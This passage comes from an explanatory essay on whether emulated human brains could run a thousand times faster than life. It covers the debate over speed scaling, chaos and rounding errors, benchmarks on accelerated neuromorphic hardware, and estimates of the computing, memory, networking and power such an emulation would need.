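Myers replied that engineers would also need a fast model of the whole universe, or the brain would be "running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank". Andrew G. agreed that the emulation would need a body and something to sense, but thought fairly simple physics would be enough to simulate the surroundings, unless someone gave the emulation a physics laboratory. Carl Shulman, another commenter, said that engineers could run the same brain and environment programs on a faster computer and get the same results sooner. The emulation could still exchange text, audio and video files with people outside.

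Myers then objected that the brain is nonlinear and that "things don't simply scale up in the same way in every parameter". Nonlinearity matters when the strength of a signal changes. If the input to the example neuron doubles, it fires 106 times a second, not the 72 that a linear response would give. But the derivation changes only the rate at which everything happens, and it works for nonlinear rules as well as linear ones. In the same comment, Myers accepted that a programmer could set the simulation's timescale at will. His remaining objections were that this would disrupt the input from outside, and that a brain cut off from all input would go insane.

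Speeding up a simulation of an engine does not make the engine turn faster by its own clock, because everything in the simulation, including the oil, speeds up equally. Marcus Ranum, a commenter with a background in computing, had argued that an accurate simulation of a V-8 engine would include its oil, so the engine should wreck itself if the simulation ran too fast. Andrew G. answered that simulating an engine at 10,000 revolutions a minute is not the same as simulating one at 1,000 and running the simulation ten times faster. Ranum withdrew the objection. His overworked engine is closer to an animal's nervous system that biologists have warmed, because heat speeds up some processes more than others.

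Ranum's other example is harder to dismiss. In the early 1980s he helped move an operating system to faster hardware, and parts of it failed because the code relied on a disk being ready after a certain number of clock ticks, which now passed faster while the disk ran at its old speed. *Comprehensive Copying Not Required for Uploading* (2013), a longer reply to Myers, argues that a change of speed has no effect on software unless programmers write code specifically to react to it. Ranum's experience shows that this is too strong, because nobody had meant the operating system to depend on the speed of the disk.

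Hallquist answered that Myers had overlooked the parts of Sandberg and Bostrom's paper about simulating a body and its surroundings. The paper lists nutrients, hormones, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals among the things an emulation may need. The human body contains perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 small chemical compounds of this kind, but their levels mostly change no faster than about once a second, and modelling them should be simple compared with modelling the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that an emulation without a copy of its original's spinal cord would lose learned control of its body. A generic cord might adapt, but the emulation could spend months of subjective time essentially paralysed. At 1,000 times brain speed, three such months would pass in a little over two hours.

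Myers was wrong about the effect of speed itself. He was right that a brain needs a body and surroundings, but his opponents agreed, and a brain would suffer without those things at ordinary speed too. But the surroundings may be harder to provide than Andrew G. suggested because, as another commenter pointed out, they include other people. To talk with a fast emulation at its own pace, a companion would also have to run a thousand times faster, and a companion with a full human mind might need as much computing as the emulation.

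Myers still dismissed uploading in *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), where he discussed the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller's argument that a wiring diagram is far from enough to reconstruct a mind. This objection to emulation is stronger than any in the dispute about clock speed, and it applies equally to an emulation that runs at a brain's normal speed.

### Chaos and the brain's own noise

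The derivation requires the fast emulation to repeat every state of the slow one, but if the brain is chaotic, the two would drift apart in practice. If the gap between two runs starts at δ₀, then while it is small it grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is a positive number that measures how chaotic the system is.

Two runs of the same program can differ slightly because computers round their results. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A faster computer may divide the additions among more processors and do them in a different order. If the resulting gap doubled every 100 milliseconds of model time, an error in the sixteenth digit would take about 53 doublings, or 5.3 seconds, to become as large as the signal.

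At a speed-up factor of 1,000, this would take 5.3 milliseconds of wall-clock time but still 5.3 seconds of model time. Speeding up the equation multiplies λ by k, along with every other rate. A fast emulation is therefore no more chaotic than a slow one when measured in model time.

Two runs of a simulation can diverge without either becoming disordered. Two weather simulations that start almost identically may differ on whether it rains on a given day next month, yet both produce plausible weather. A commenter on Myers's post who had studied computational chemistry described the same behaviour in simulations of molecules. Rounding errors soon send individual molecules along different paths, but chemists can still calculate the thermodynamics and other properties of the whole system. He worried, though, that rounding might gradually produce strange artefacts in a simulated brain.

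Small differences in brain activity can affect what an animal does. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. But a person's sanity doesn't seem to depend on one exact sequence of brain activity. Sandberg and Bostrom mention people whose brain activity stopped for a time when they nearly drowned in cold water. The activity had to restart from the brain's structure, and these people still recovered as themselves.

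Sandberg and Bostrom's standard allows for this kind of divergence, because it requires only that a model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, which comes from sources such as unreliable synapses and heat. Over a very long run, however, a small error that is always in the same direction can matter more than large random noise. Suppose noise moves a synapse's strength up or down by one unit a day at random, while an error in the model raises it by a hundredth of a unit every day. After 10,000 days, the noise typically adds up to only 100 units, because random changes partly cancel, and the error has also reached 100. After 100,000 days, the noise typically amounts to about 316 units and the error to 1,000, unless something pulls the synapse back towards its usual strength, as some processes in living brains do.

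At a factor of 1,000, the emulation would go through 10,000 days of model time, or about 27 years, in ten days of real time. An emulation meant to run for centuries therefore needs errors that are small and cancel out over time. The neuron with 1-millisecond steps would not meet this requirement, because it always fires slightly too slowly.

### What a fast emulation inherits

The scaling argument compares a fast emulation with a slow one. Both could still behave differently from the person whose brain the engineers copied, because f may leave out something important. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the necessary details might include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), hormones, ion concentrations, direct electrical connections between neurons and the diffusion of signalling molecules. They say that only experiments can settle which of these are needed.

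An omission of this kind could be hard to spot. One commenter on Myers's post recalled a chip that engineers had designed by artificial evolution. It depended on stray electrical effects that chip designers normally try to eliminate. A copy that reproduced only the intended circuit would presumably have failed, and running it at a different speed wouldn't have helped. The brain also evolved, and it may rely on effects that a modeller would be tempted to leave out.

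The mathematics also can't show that anyone could build a fast enough computer, although small electronic circuits that imitate neurons already partly test the scaling. It can't settle whether the emulation has experiences, or whether they last as long for it as its model time suggests.

Even with a perfect copy and a fast enough computer, the argument doesn't imply that the emulation would be mentally healthy. Any weakness it inherits would appear at the same point in model time at any speed. If a mind would break down after ten years in a particular simulated world, running it a thousand times faster would bring on the breakdown in less than four days of real time.

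## Experiments with neural circuits that run faster than life

Several laboratories run networks of model neurons faster than living ones, in some cases a thousand times faster or more. At those speeds, small networks keep their normal patterns of firing, and some learn simple tasks. These experiments test the scaling argument in hardware. They can't show how a mind would cope, because their largest network running a thousand times faster than life has far fewer neurons than a fruit fly.

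Engineers can run neural circuits faster than life in two ways. A digital machine works through the same time steps as any other simulation but finishes them sooner. An analogue chip's neurons are small electronic circuits that obey roughly the same equations as living cells but with much shorter time constants, so the chip needs no time steps. Digital machines can handle bigger networks and repeat a run exactly, but the fastest has reached about twenty times the speed of life when simulating a piece of brain with realistic connections.

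### A square millimetre of cortex

In 2014 the neuroscientists Potjans and Diesmann published a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the same simple kind as in the fly model, and about 300 million synapses. The neurons form four layers of excitatory and inhibitory cells and fire about three times a second on average. Each one contacts almost 4,000 others, roughly as many as in real cortex. Earlier models usually had fewer connections, and researchers could not be sure how much that changed the models' activity.

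Computers at first needed several minutes to simulate each second. Nobody organised a competition, but laboratories began using the model to compare their machines, and Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive community race*, collected the results. These are the main ones:

| Year | Machine | Real-time factor | Compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, built from many low-power processors | 20 | 20 times slower |
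| 2018 | Cluster of 12 conventional computers | 2.5 | 2.5 times slower |
| 2018 | One graphics processor | 1.8 | 1.8 times slower |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, with better software | 1 | same speed |
| 2021 | One graphics processor | 0.7 | 1.4 times faster |
| 2022 | Two conventional computers | 0.53 | 1.9 times faster |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, a cluster of reprogrammable chips | 0.25 | 4 times faster |
| 2023 | One newer graphics processor | 0.27 | 3.7 times faster |
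| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards of reprogrammable chips | 0.05 | 20 times faster |

SpiNNaker ran slowly at first because of the time step the model required. Its designers meant it to run in real time with steps of 1 millisecond, but the 2018 study found that this model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds to behave correctly.

Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023) built the fastest machine in the table at RWTH Aachen University and described it in *neuroAIx-Framework*. It runs at 20.36 times the speed of life, so each step takes 4.9 microseconds. Much of that time is spent on coordination, because a board can't start its next step until it has confirmation that its neighbours' spikes have arrived. When the team cut the network to a thousandth of its size, or 77 neurons, the full cluster ran only 34 times faster than life. A single board, with no neighbours to wait for, ran the same 77 neurons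 124 times faster than life.

In June 2025, Schöfmann's *Accelerated cortical microcircuit simulations on massively distributed memory* reported a fifteenfold speed-up for the full model on Graphcore processors, which spread their memory among many small cores so that data doesn't have far to travel. The program could run even faster at lower precision, but that shortcut can change what the neurons do. The review by Senk and colleagues still listed the twentyfold result from 2023 as the digital record.

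They propose a hundredfold speed-up as the next goal because learning takes minutes or hours of model time, and a researcher often needs to see the result of one simulation before designing the next. They think dedicated hardware could plausibly reach that speed with smaller transistors, while conventional processors would struggle to reach even tenfold without much better algorithms.

### What the accuracy checks miss

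Because this network is chaotic, researchers check a fast simulation by comparing its statistics with those from a trusted program, usually NEST, rather than requiring the two to match spike for spike. They compare how often each neuron fires, how irregular the gaps between its spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons tend to fire together. Senk and colleagues recommend 15 minutes of model time for this, because in shorter runs chance correlations can hide the real ones.

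neuroAIx passed comfortably. In 15 simulated minutes it produced 222.5 million spikes, and NEST produced 221.5 million from the same starting point. The difference is 0.46%, while two random versions of the network on the same machine can differ by more than 1%. The other statistics also agreed closely with the reference runs. Running twenty times faster than life did no visible damage.

But Senk and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Dasbach and colleagues replaced the model's varied synaptic strengths with averages and got identical correlation measures. A simulation could therefore lose all the differences in strength between individual synapses of the same type and still pass that part of the test. In a brain, those differences probably help to store long-term memories.

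The IBM system saves a great deal of memory by regenerating each synapse from a random seed whenever it is needed to deliver a spike, instead of storing it. But a synapse regenerated this way can't keep a change. Kauth and colleagues rejected the method for that reason and because it can't reproduce a connectome from real tissue.

The benchmark model has no plasticity, body or task. The checks would detect a network that fell silent or went into something like a seizure, but not one that had lost its memories.

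### Neurons made of circuits

The best-known analogue system is BrainScaleS, which a group at Heidelberg University has developed over many years. Each of its neurons stores charge on a tiny capacitor, and the voltage v follows

C dv/dt = −g(v − v₀) + I

Here C is the capacitance, g is how easily charge leaks away, v₀ is the resting voltage and I is the current from incoming spikes. This is the leaky neuron again, with a time constant of C/g, which might be 20 milliseconds in a living cell and is around 20 microseconds on the chip. The chip doesn't have to calculate the voltage, because a real capacitor follows the equation. It sends only the spikes as digital signals.

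The current chip, BrainScaleS-2, has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses and runs a thousand times faster than life, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022). Every neuron has its own circuit, so a large network runs as fast as a small one if it fits on the chip.

The speed comes with a loss of precision. Each synapse can have only 64 different strengths. Manufacturing also leaves small differences between circuits that should be identical, which engineers call mismatch or fixed-pattern noise. Time constants vary especially widely, so the Heidelberg group measures each neuron and adjusts its settings. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues reported in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) that this calibration brought neurons on an early prototype to within 5% of their targets.

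Even a 5% error matters for the scaling argument, which assumes that everything speeds up by the same factor. A voltage whose time constant is 5% too long changes about 950 times faster than it would in a living neuron, instead of 1,000 times faster. The chips never meet this assumption exactly, so experiments on them partly test how much variation in speed a network can tolerate.

Heat and interference between wires add a second kind of noise, which changes from moment to moment, so the same input can produce different spikes on two occasions. The chip also can't pause or repeat a run exactly. If a network on it began to behave strangely, an engineer couldn't replay the episode in slow motion to check whether speed was the cause. The nearest substitute would be a digital simulation of the same network, but it wouldn't share the chip's particular flaws.

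### Learning to play Pong

Wunderlich and colleagues used a prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. A ball bounces off three walls, and a paddle guards the fourth side. Each column of the playing field has its own input, which receives spikes when the ball is in that column. The output neuron that fires most determines which column the paddle moves towards. The closer that column is to the ball, the larger the reward, and a column too far away earns nothing.

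The network starts without knowing which output goes with which input. After each round, every synapse changes by

Δw = β(R − b)e

R is the reward, b is the average reward from recent rounds, and β sets the speed of learning. The last term, e, measures how closely the receiving neuron's spikes followed the sending neuron's. Synapses that contributed to a round grow stronger if it goes better than usual and weaken if it goes worse. The reward plays a role similar to dopamine's in a brain.

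Within seconds, equivalent to hours of model time, the network learned to keep the paddle roughly under the ball. Ordinary software running the same task was at least ten times slower. A small digital processor on the chip ran the game, calculated the reward and updated the synapses, so feedback kept pace with the network and nothing off the chip delayed learning.

The momentary fluctuations were useful because they made the network try different moves, and learning made up for the mismatch between circuits. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues, 2019) reports a later version of the experiment, in which neurons on an uncalibrated chip differed greatly in how easily they fired. Training weakened the synapses that would have disrupted the tracking until they could no longer set off a spike.

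This remedy would be riskier for an emulated person. The Pong network's synapses could be changed to suit a particular chip because they held nothing that needed preserving. Retraining a scanned brain's synapses to suit the hardware could alter the memories and habits that the scan was supposed to preserve. Engineers would need much more closely matched circuits, or corrections that leave the synapses alone.

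Billaudelle and colleagues also tested a network that rewires itself. It had to tell species of iris apart by petal size, using signals from 48 artificial receptors. Each output neuron could connect to only some of the receptors at once, and in the strictest version to only an eighth of them. From time to time the chip removed weak synapses and tried new ones at random. The network reached nearly perfect accuracy, although it took longer with fewer connections. Removing and replacing connections, as a brain does, can therefore also work at a thousandfold speed-up, at least on this scale.

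The Pong player is very limited, since it follows the ball but doesn't anticipate where it will go. Still, it is direct evidence that learning from reward can work at a thousandfold speed-up when the neurons, synapses and game all speed up together.

### An insect that finds its way home

A bee can wander in search of food and then fly straight back to its nest because it keeps a running record of how far it has gone in each direction. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024), Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues copied the brain circuit that seems to keep this record, using 18 neurons on a BrainScaleS-2 prototype.

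Eight neurons kept the record, eight compared it with the insect's current heading, and two steered. Virtual sensors supplied the heading and speed. The record itself lay in synaptic strengths, which changed at each update by

Δw = h(r₁ − r₂ − k)

where r₁ is the firing rate of a speed sensor, r₂ is that of a compass sensor for one direction, and h and k are constants. The compass sensor fires most when the insect faces its direction. The strengths therefore build up fastest for the opposite direction, which points home. Sixty-four strengths were too few for this, so the team combined sixteen synapses into one with about a thousand possible strengths.

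Each flight lasted 200 milliseconds, or 200 seconds of model time. The insect wandered at random for the first quarter of the flight, and then the network took control. Over 1,000 flights the insect always headed home in the right direction, and its average error was 4.9% of the typical distance travelled from the nest. The team then reduced the error to 1.0% by using an evolutionary program to adjust 26 of the synaptic strengths, testing 15 insects in each of 320 generations.

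Those 4,800 flights took 32 minutes, compared with more than 11 days at ordinary speed. At a thousand times ordinary speed, they would have taken 16 minutes. The system therefore ran about 500 times faster than life, including the time for setup and reading out results.

In an article for *ERCIM News*, Baumbach, Billaudelle and colleagues report that the same kind of experiment covered 5.5 biological hours of exploration in 20 seconds. That total seems to combine many short flights, since their illustration shows 100 separate paths, and 100 flights of 200 seconds add up to almost exactly 5.5 hours. If so, the network never had to remember anything for more than a few minutes.

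The insect's body and surroundings also had to run a thousand times faster. The chip's digital processor simulated both, and the workload was heavy even though the world was flat and empty. The processor had to be ready to send sensory spikes every 10 microseconds, which left about a thousand cycles between them. Moving the insect and updating its memory took longer than that, so the team split the work into three parts and fitted them between spikes. The insect's position changed only ten times per simulated second.

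### Driving a real motor

A real machine can't speed up to match the chip's speed. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (2020) describes a set-up in which the chip's spikes drove two motors that moved a sensor, and the sensor's signals went back to the chip. Stradmann and Schemmel built a faster general-purpose connection and used it to run a small electric motor (*Closing the loop*, 2024).

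This kind of motor turns only if something switches the current in its coils at the right moments. A magnetic sensor measured the motor's angle and sent it to the chip as spikes on one of 256 channels. Six neurons received these spikes, and each controlled one of the six transistors that switched the coils. The network learned by copying recordings of a conventional controller, and an ordinary computer calculated the changes to the network's synapses. The trained network kept the motor turning.

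A spike could leave the chip, pass through the interface and return in 1.2 microseconds, or 1.2 milliseconds of model time, which is fast even for a brain. Bandwidth was a tighter limit, because the connection could carry only 1.5 million spikes per second of real time. If all 256 channels were busy, each would get fewer than six spikes per simulated second.

The motor was also very slow relative to the network. At its rated speed of 205 turns a minute, one turn takes nearly five minutes of model time. This didn't matter, because the network only had to convert the motor's current angle into the right switch settings, without storing past positions or planning future ones. The delay would be a much bigger problem for a network that had to retain information from the start of a movement until its end, so this success is weak evidence about fast minds in slow bodies.

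### A year of cortex in 53 minutes

The older BrainScaleS-1 system is much larger and usually runs ten thousand times faster than life. Its 384 chips remain joined on a silicon disc, or wafer, 20 centimetres across. Together they have about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses.

Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, used one wafer to simulate the same piece of cortex as the digital machines, but they had to shrink the model. The full version needs seven times as many synapses as the wafer has. A neuron with thousands of inputs also takes up several circuits, and some connections have no free path across the wafer. The final version had 7,712 neurons and 2.37 million synapses, a tenth of the original neurons and less than a hundredth of the synapses. The team strengthened the remaining synapses to make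 up for the lost input and slowed the fastest ones to suit the hardware. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) develops ways to predict how large a random network can get before the wafer loses connections.

Schmidt and colleagues made the same changes to a NEST simulation, and the two versions fired at similar rates. Then they left the wafer running for 53 minutes, or more than a year of model time. When they measured the firing rates again, the network was still stable.

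This experiment covers far more model time than any other here. The result is encouraging because the electronics didn't drift far enough from their settings to upset the network, and the activity neither died out nor grew out of control. But the team had expected the network to stay stable, and its synapses were fixed, so we can't tell from this run whether a network that learns would gradually become unstable.

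Monitoring such a network is also difficult. At ten thousand times the speed of life, a neuron that fires 30 times per simulated second sends 300,000 spikes every real second. In a test with a different network of 2,083 neurons, the team recorded only 30 of them, because the wafer's external links couldn't carry all the spikes at high firing rates. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) examines those links. Anyone monitoring a fast emulation for early signs of trouble would face the same limit, and might have to choose in advance which few neurons to record.

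Preparation time also cancels the speed advantage for short runs. The wafer simulates ten seconds of model time in a millisecond, but changing the inputs and synaptic strengths and then running the network takes about ten seconds in all. An experimenter who changes something after every short run therefore gets no more model time per hour than a living brain would.

The wafer's synapses can learn, but Schmidt and colleagues didn't use this ability. The Pong network learned for hours of model time, and the cortical network ran for a year without learning. An emulated person would have to do both at once, and for much longer.

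## Whether a human-sized emulation could reach a thousandfold speed-up

A detailed model of a human brain would be hard to run more than a few times faster than a biological brain on today's data-centre hardware. A thousandfold speed-up would take millions of graphics processors and the output of several large power stations. No known law of physics rules it out, though, and purpose-built hardware could need far less equipment and power. The main obstacle is moving data quickly enough, and some solutions would change how the emulation behaves.

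### How much computing a human brain needs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the requirements of two kinds of model. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the effect of each spike rises and then fades. The moderately detailed one divides every neuron into five compartments, models the ion channels in each, and includes synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Both leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glial cells, so neither could form a lasting memory.

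The table below gives approximate requirements for emulating 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses at life speed, with 10,000 time steps per second. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| | Simple model | Moderately detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for neurons | at most 0.003 exaflops | 0.3 exaflops |
| Arithmetic for synapses | 7 exaflops | 14 exaflops |
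| Memory for synapses | 1.4 petabytes | 2.7 petabytes |

The synapse figures assume that each simple synapse needs four operations per step and two stored numbers, and that each detailed one needs twice as many of both. Schons gives similar totals for a human brain, about 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes. The detailed neurons need at least a hundred times more arithmetic than the simple ones, but the total only doubles, because there are about 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

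El Capitan, a supercomputer that cost roughly $600 million, has reached 1.74 exaflops on a standard speed test and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. It could hold the detailed model in memory but would be eight times too slow to run it in this way at the speed of a living brain. A thousandfold speed-up would take the computing power of about 8,000 such machines, although the model would still fit in the memory of one.

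The level of detail in an emulation can affect the computing power it needs more than the speed-up does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom made in 2008: 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that also follows their metabolism. Going from the spiking network to the electrical model multiplies the computing power needed by 10,000, ten times the increase from a thousandfold speed-up.

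### Why data is a bigger problem than arithmetic

A program can avoid most of the arithmetic for synapses. Between spikes, the quantities that describe a synapse simply decay towards their resting values, roughly as

s(t) = s₀ e^(−t/τ)

The program can calculate the whole decay of s at once when the next spike arrives, instead of updating s 10,000 times a second. This method is called event-driven simulation, and apart from rounding it gives the same answer. If a synapse receives one spike a second, it takes about 100 operations instead of 80,000. The detailed model then needs only about 0.35 exaflops, mostly for its neurons, which still need regular updates because their ion channels change continuously. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the method saves less computation in dense networks with many spikes.

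Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory. If the program updated every synapse at every step, it would have to read 27 million terabytes a second even at life speed. That would take 9 million H100s, while about 200,000 could do the arithmetic. Event-driven simulation reduces the traffic to roughly 11,000 terabytes a second, because the program reads and rewrites a synapse only when a spike reaches it.

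Processors also have to send spikes to one another. Lu and colleagues' human-sized model ran at about 1/120 the speed of a brain, which Schons attributes mainly to communication, because the processors spent much of their time waiting for data from their neighbours.

Hardware progress has worsened this imbalance. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years for arithmetic, 29 for memory and 41 for links.

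### The estimate of five times life speed

A detailed estimate published online in 2026 puts the limit for a human emulation at about five times life speed. Its author says the AI model Claude helped extensively with the calculations and wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware figures. The main steps are simple enough to check by hand.

The estimate adds the data needed for long-term learning, which roughly doubles the memory per synapse. It then saves memory by storing many numbers less precisely and deleting weak synapses. What remains is about 2 petabytes, which takes roughly 20,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Each processor has to update 4.3 million neurons at every step, at about 345 operations per neuron, and can perform 130 trillion low-precision operations a second. The neurons alone therefore take

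4.3 million × 345 ÷ 130 trillion per second ≈ 11 microseconds

An emulation that advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has 100 microseconds to compute each step when it runs at the speed of a brain. At five times that speed it has 20 microseconds, enough for the neurons with some time left for synapses and messages. At ten times it has 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone. At a hundred times it has one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

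The arithmetic is right, but five times life speed looks optimistic for this machine because of memory traffic. After the deletions, about 100 trillion synapses remain. If each receives one spike a second, and each spike moves 64 bytes, the total is 6,400 terabytes a second. In theory, 20,000 H100s can move 60,000 terabytes a second, enough for nine times life speed. But the spikes reach synapses scattered across memory, and by the estimate's own assumption, processors achieve only 10 to 30% of their rated speed on such reads, which reduces the result to one to three times life speed.

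The estimate also assumes the minimum number of processors that can hold the model. An operator who cared more about speed than cost could spread the brain over more. About 2.3 million H100s could update all the neurons in 100 nanoseconds, the length of a step at a thousandfold speed-up. Handling the memory traffic in the same time would require 7 to 21 million. A forecast based on chip production put the world's stock of AI hardware at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One emulated person might therefore occupy between a sixth and a half of that stock.

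### What fits into 100 nanoseconds

Even with enough processors, each step at a thousandfold speed-up is very short. A 3 gigahertz chip completes 300 clock cycles in 100 nanoseconds, and fetching one item from a separate memory chip can take that long. A fast emulation would therefore need to keep its most urgent data on the processor chip or request it well in advance.

Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, and a signal in glass fibre travels only about 20. A hall with millions of processors is far larger than that. If every processor needed data from every other one before starting the next step, a thousandfold speed-up would be impossible in such a building, however fast the chips were.

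A spike travelling at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross a 10-centimetre nerve fibre between two brain regions, so nothing that happens in one region can affect the other through that fibre any sooner. If each simulation step covers 0.1 milliseconds, a processor simulating the receiving region can work through 100 steps before it needs the spike.

At a thousandfold speed-up, the 10-millisecond delay becomes 10 microseconds, which is a hundred times longer than one step and long enough for light to travel 3 kilometres. The processors could collect spikes for 5 microseconds, send them as a batch, and allow another 5 microseconds for the batch to arrive, which today's fast networks can manage. The simulation program NEST already uses a version of this method, exchanging spikes only at intervals equal to the shortest delay in the network.

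An emulation would have less time to deliver signals that travel along faster fibres, and less still for signals between neighbouring neurons. A spike often takes about a millisecond to affect a nearby cell, which would shrink to about a microsecond at a thousandfold speed-up. Some neurons also have direct electrical connections with almost no delay. Engineers would have to put closely connected neurons on the same chip or adjacent chips, so the machine's layout would roughly follow the brain's. With 20 million processors, each would hold about 4,000 neurons, far fewer than the 77,000 under a square millimetre of cortex, so many short connections would have to cross between chips.

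So the delay between distant regions doesn't rule out a thousandfold speed-up, and the estimate of five times life speed overstates the need for every processor to synchronise at each step. But giving messages more time to arrive doesn't reduce their number. At one spike per neuron per simulated second, a thousandfold emulation produces 86 trillion spikes every real second. If each spike goes to 100 other processors as a 64-bit message, the network must carry about 550 million gigabits a second. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Andregg, who announced Eon's fly, put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. At that price the network would cost $5.5 billion, compared with $5.5 million at life speed.

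### Hardware built for the purpose

Graphics processors are poorly suited to brain emulation. Much of an H100's advertised speed comes from circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers, an operation that AI models use constantly but brain models rarely need. Its arithmetic circuits also share a connection to a separate main memory. A chip designed for brain emulation could place a small amount of memory next to each arithmetic unit, so that millions of synapses could change at once without sharing a connection.

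Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest machines designed along these lines, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Seventy-five of them would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 1,300 to provide 170 trillion synapses. Those machines would still have to run sufficiently detailed models at the required speed.

The analogue BrainScaleS-2 chips already run a thousand times faster than biological neurons, but emulating a human brain would take 1.3 billion of them to provide enough synapses. The older wafers each hold more synapses, but the emulation would still need about 4 million of them, and their network would have to carry the same number of spikes. Smaller circuits could greatly reduce these numbers, though the mismatch between circuits would remain a problem.

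### Does the cost rise in step with the speed?

Hanson claims that the cost of running an em is probably proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. He assumes specialised hardware with many parallel processors. Grace explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015) that an em running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but roughly the same memory, so doubling the speed roughly doubles the cost as long as computing power accounts for most of it.

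The figures for graphics processors support this up to a thousandfold speed-up. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, the 20,000 H100s needed for life speed cost $40,000 an hour. A thousandfold emulation on 7 to 21 million of them would cost $14 million to $42 million an hour, but would simulate 1,000 hours in that time. That is $14,000 to $42,000 per simulated hour, compared with $40,000 at life speed. The true cost would be higher, because these figures leave out the extra network and assume that the work divides evenly.

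It is harder to believe that speed would still rise in proportion to hardware near a millionfold speed-up. Each 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation would have to be computed in a tenth of a nanosecond. That is less than one clock cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip, so an ordinary processor couldn't finish one operation per step. A 10-millisecond delay between brain regions would shrink to 10 nanoseconds. Light travels only 3 metres in that time, so the machine would have to fit into a small room and still get rid of its heat. Analogue circuits or much faster switches might help, but adding more of today's processors would not.

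The claim also looks doubtful below human speed. Grace reports Hanson's middle estimate that memory becomes as expensive as computing only at a ten-billionth of human speed. On H100s, memory already determines the number of processors needed at human speed, so halving the speed would save almost nothing. The results probably differ because Hanson's estimate relies partly on the price of hard disks. A very slow emulation could keep its synapses on a disk, but one running at human speed or faster needs them in much more expensive memory.

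### Power and heat

An H100 uses up to about 700 watts. Twenty thousand of them need 14 megawatts, and 7 to 21 million need roughly 5 to 15 gigawatts, before counting the network and cooling. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A thousand brains would together have as much mental life per hour as one emulation running a thousand times faster, and they use only 20 kilowatts.

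Nearly all the electricity the processors use turns into heat, which limits how tightly engineers can pack them. Spreading them out makes cooling easier, but signals then have further to travel. Hanson expects branching cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of em cities. The pipes might take in a slurry of ice and carry out water close to boiling.

He also expects ems to run on reversible hardware, which recovers much of the energy that ordinary circuits lose with each operation, and thinks an em running at human speed could use much less energy than a human brain. Nobody has built a reversible computer near this scale. Reversible circuits save energy partly by switching gradually, so they lose more per operation when they switch faster. A fast emulation would therefore need either many more slow circuits working in parallel or more energy per operation.

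### Shortcuts that could change the person

Since running an emulation faster takes so much computing power, engineers would have good reason to look for ways to reduce the computation. Event-driven updates, which update synapses only when events such as spikes occur, don't change the model, but most other shortcuts do.

A coarser neuron model is the obvious choice, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that leaky integrate-and-fire neurons can't reproduce bursts of spikes or a varying firing threshold. The Izhikevich model, a popular compromise, can produce bursts with little extra computation, but its behaviour can change with the length of the time step. Doubling the step to save time might make one type of neuron behave more like another.

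Models that need much less computing may be enough for intelligence. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, investigated how much computing would match the brain's abilities, using four methods and conversations with more than 30 experts. Its central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand times that is one exaflop, which the supercomputer El Capitan already exceeds. But a program with those abilities could be only a simulation, such as a neural network trained to predict an emulation's next few seconds of behaviour. Its weaknesses under isolation, or after a subjective century, might be quite different from the original's.

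The estimate of 20,000 processors depends on deleting weak synapses, which saves both memory and time. Synaptic strengths vary widely, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the weakest half of the synapses supply about 16% of the total strength, and the weakest 90% supply about 61%. The earlier example neuron fires 36 times a second. Losing 16% of its input reduces that rate to 22, and losing 61% silences it. Engineers could strengthen the remaining synapses to restore the average rate, but the deleted ones might have held faint memories or grown stronger with later learning.

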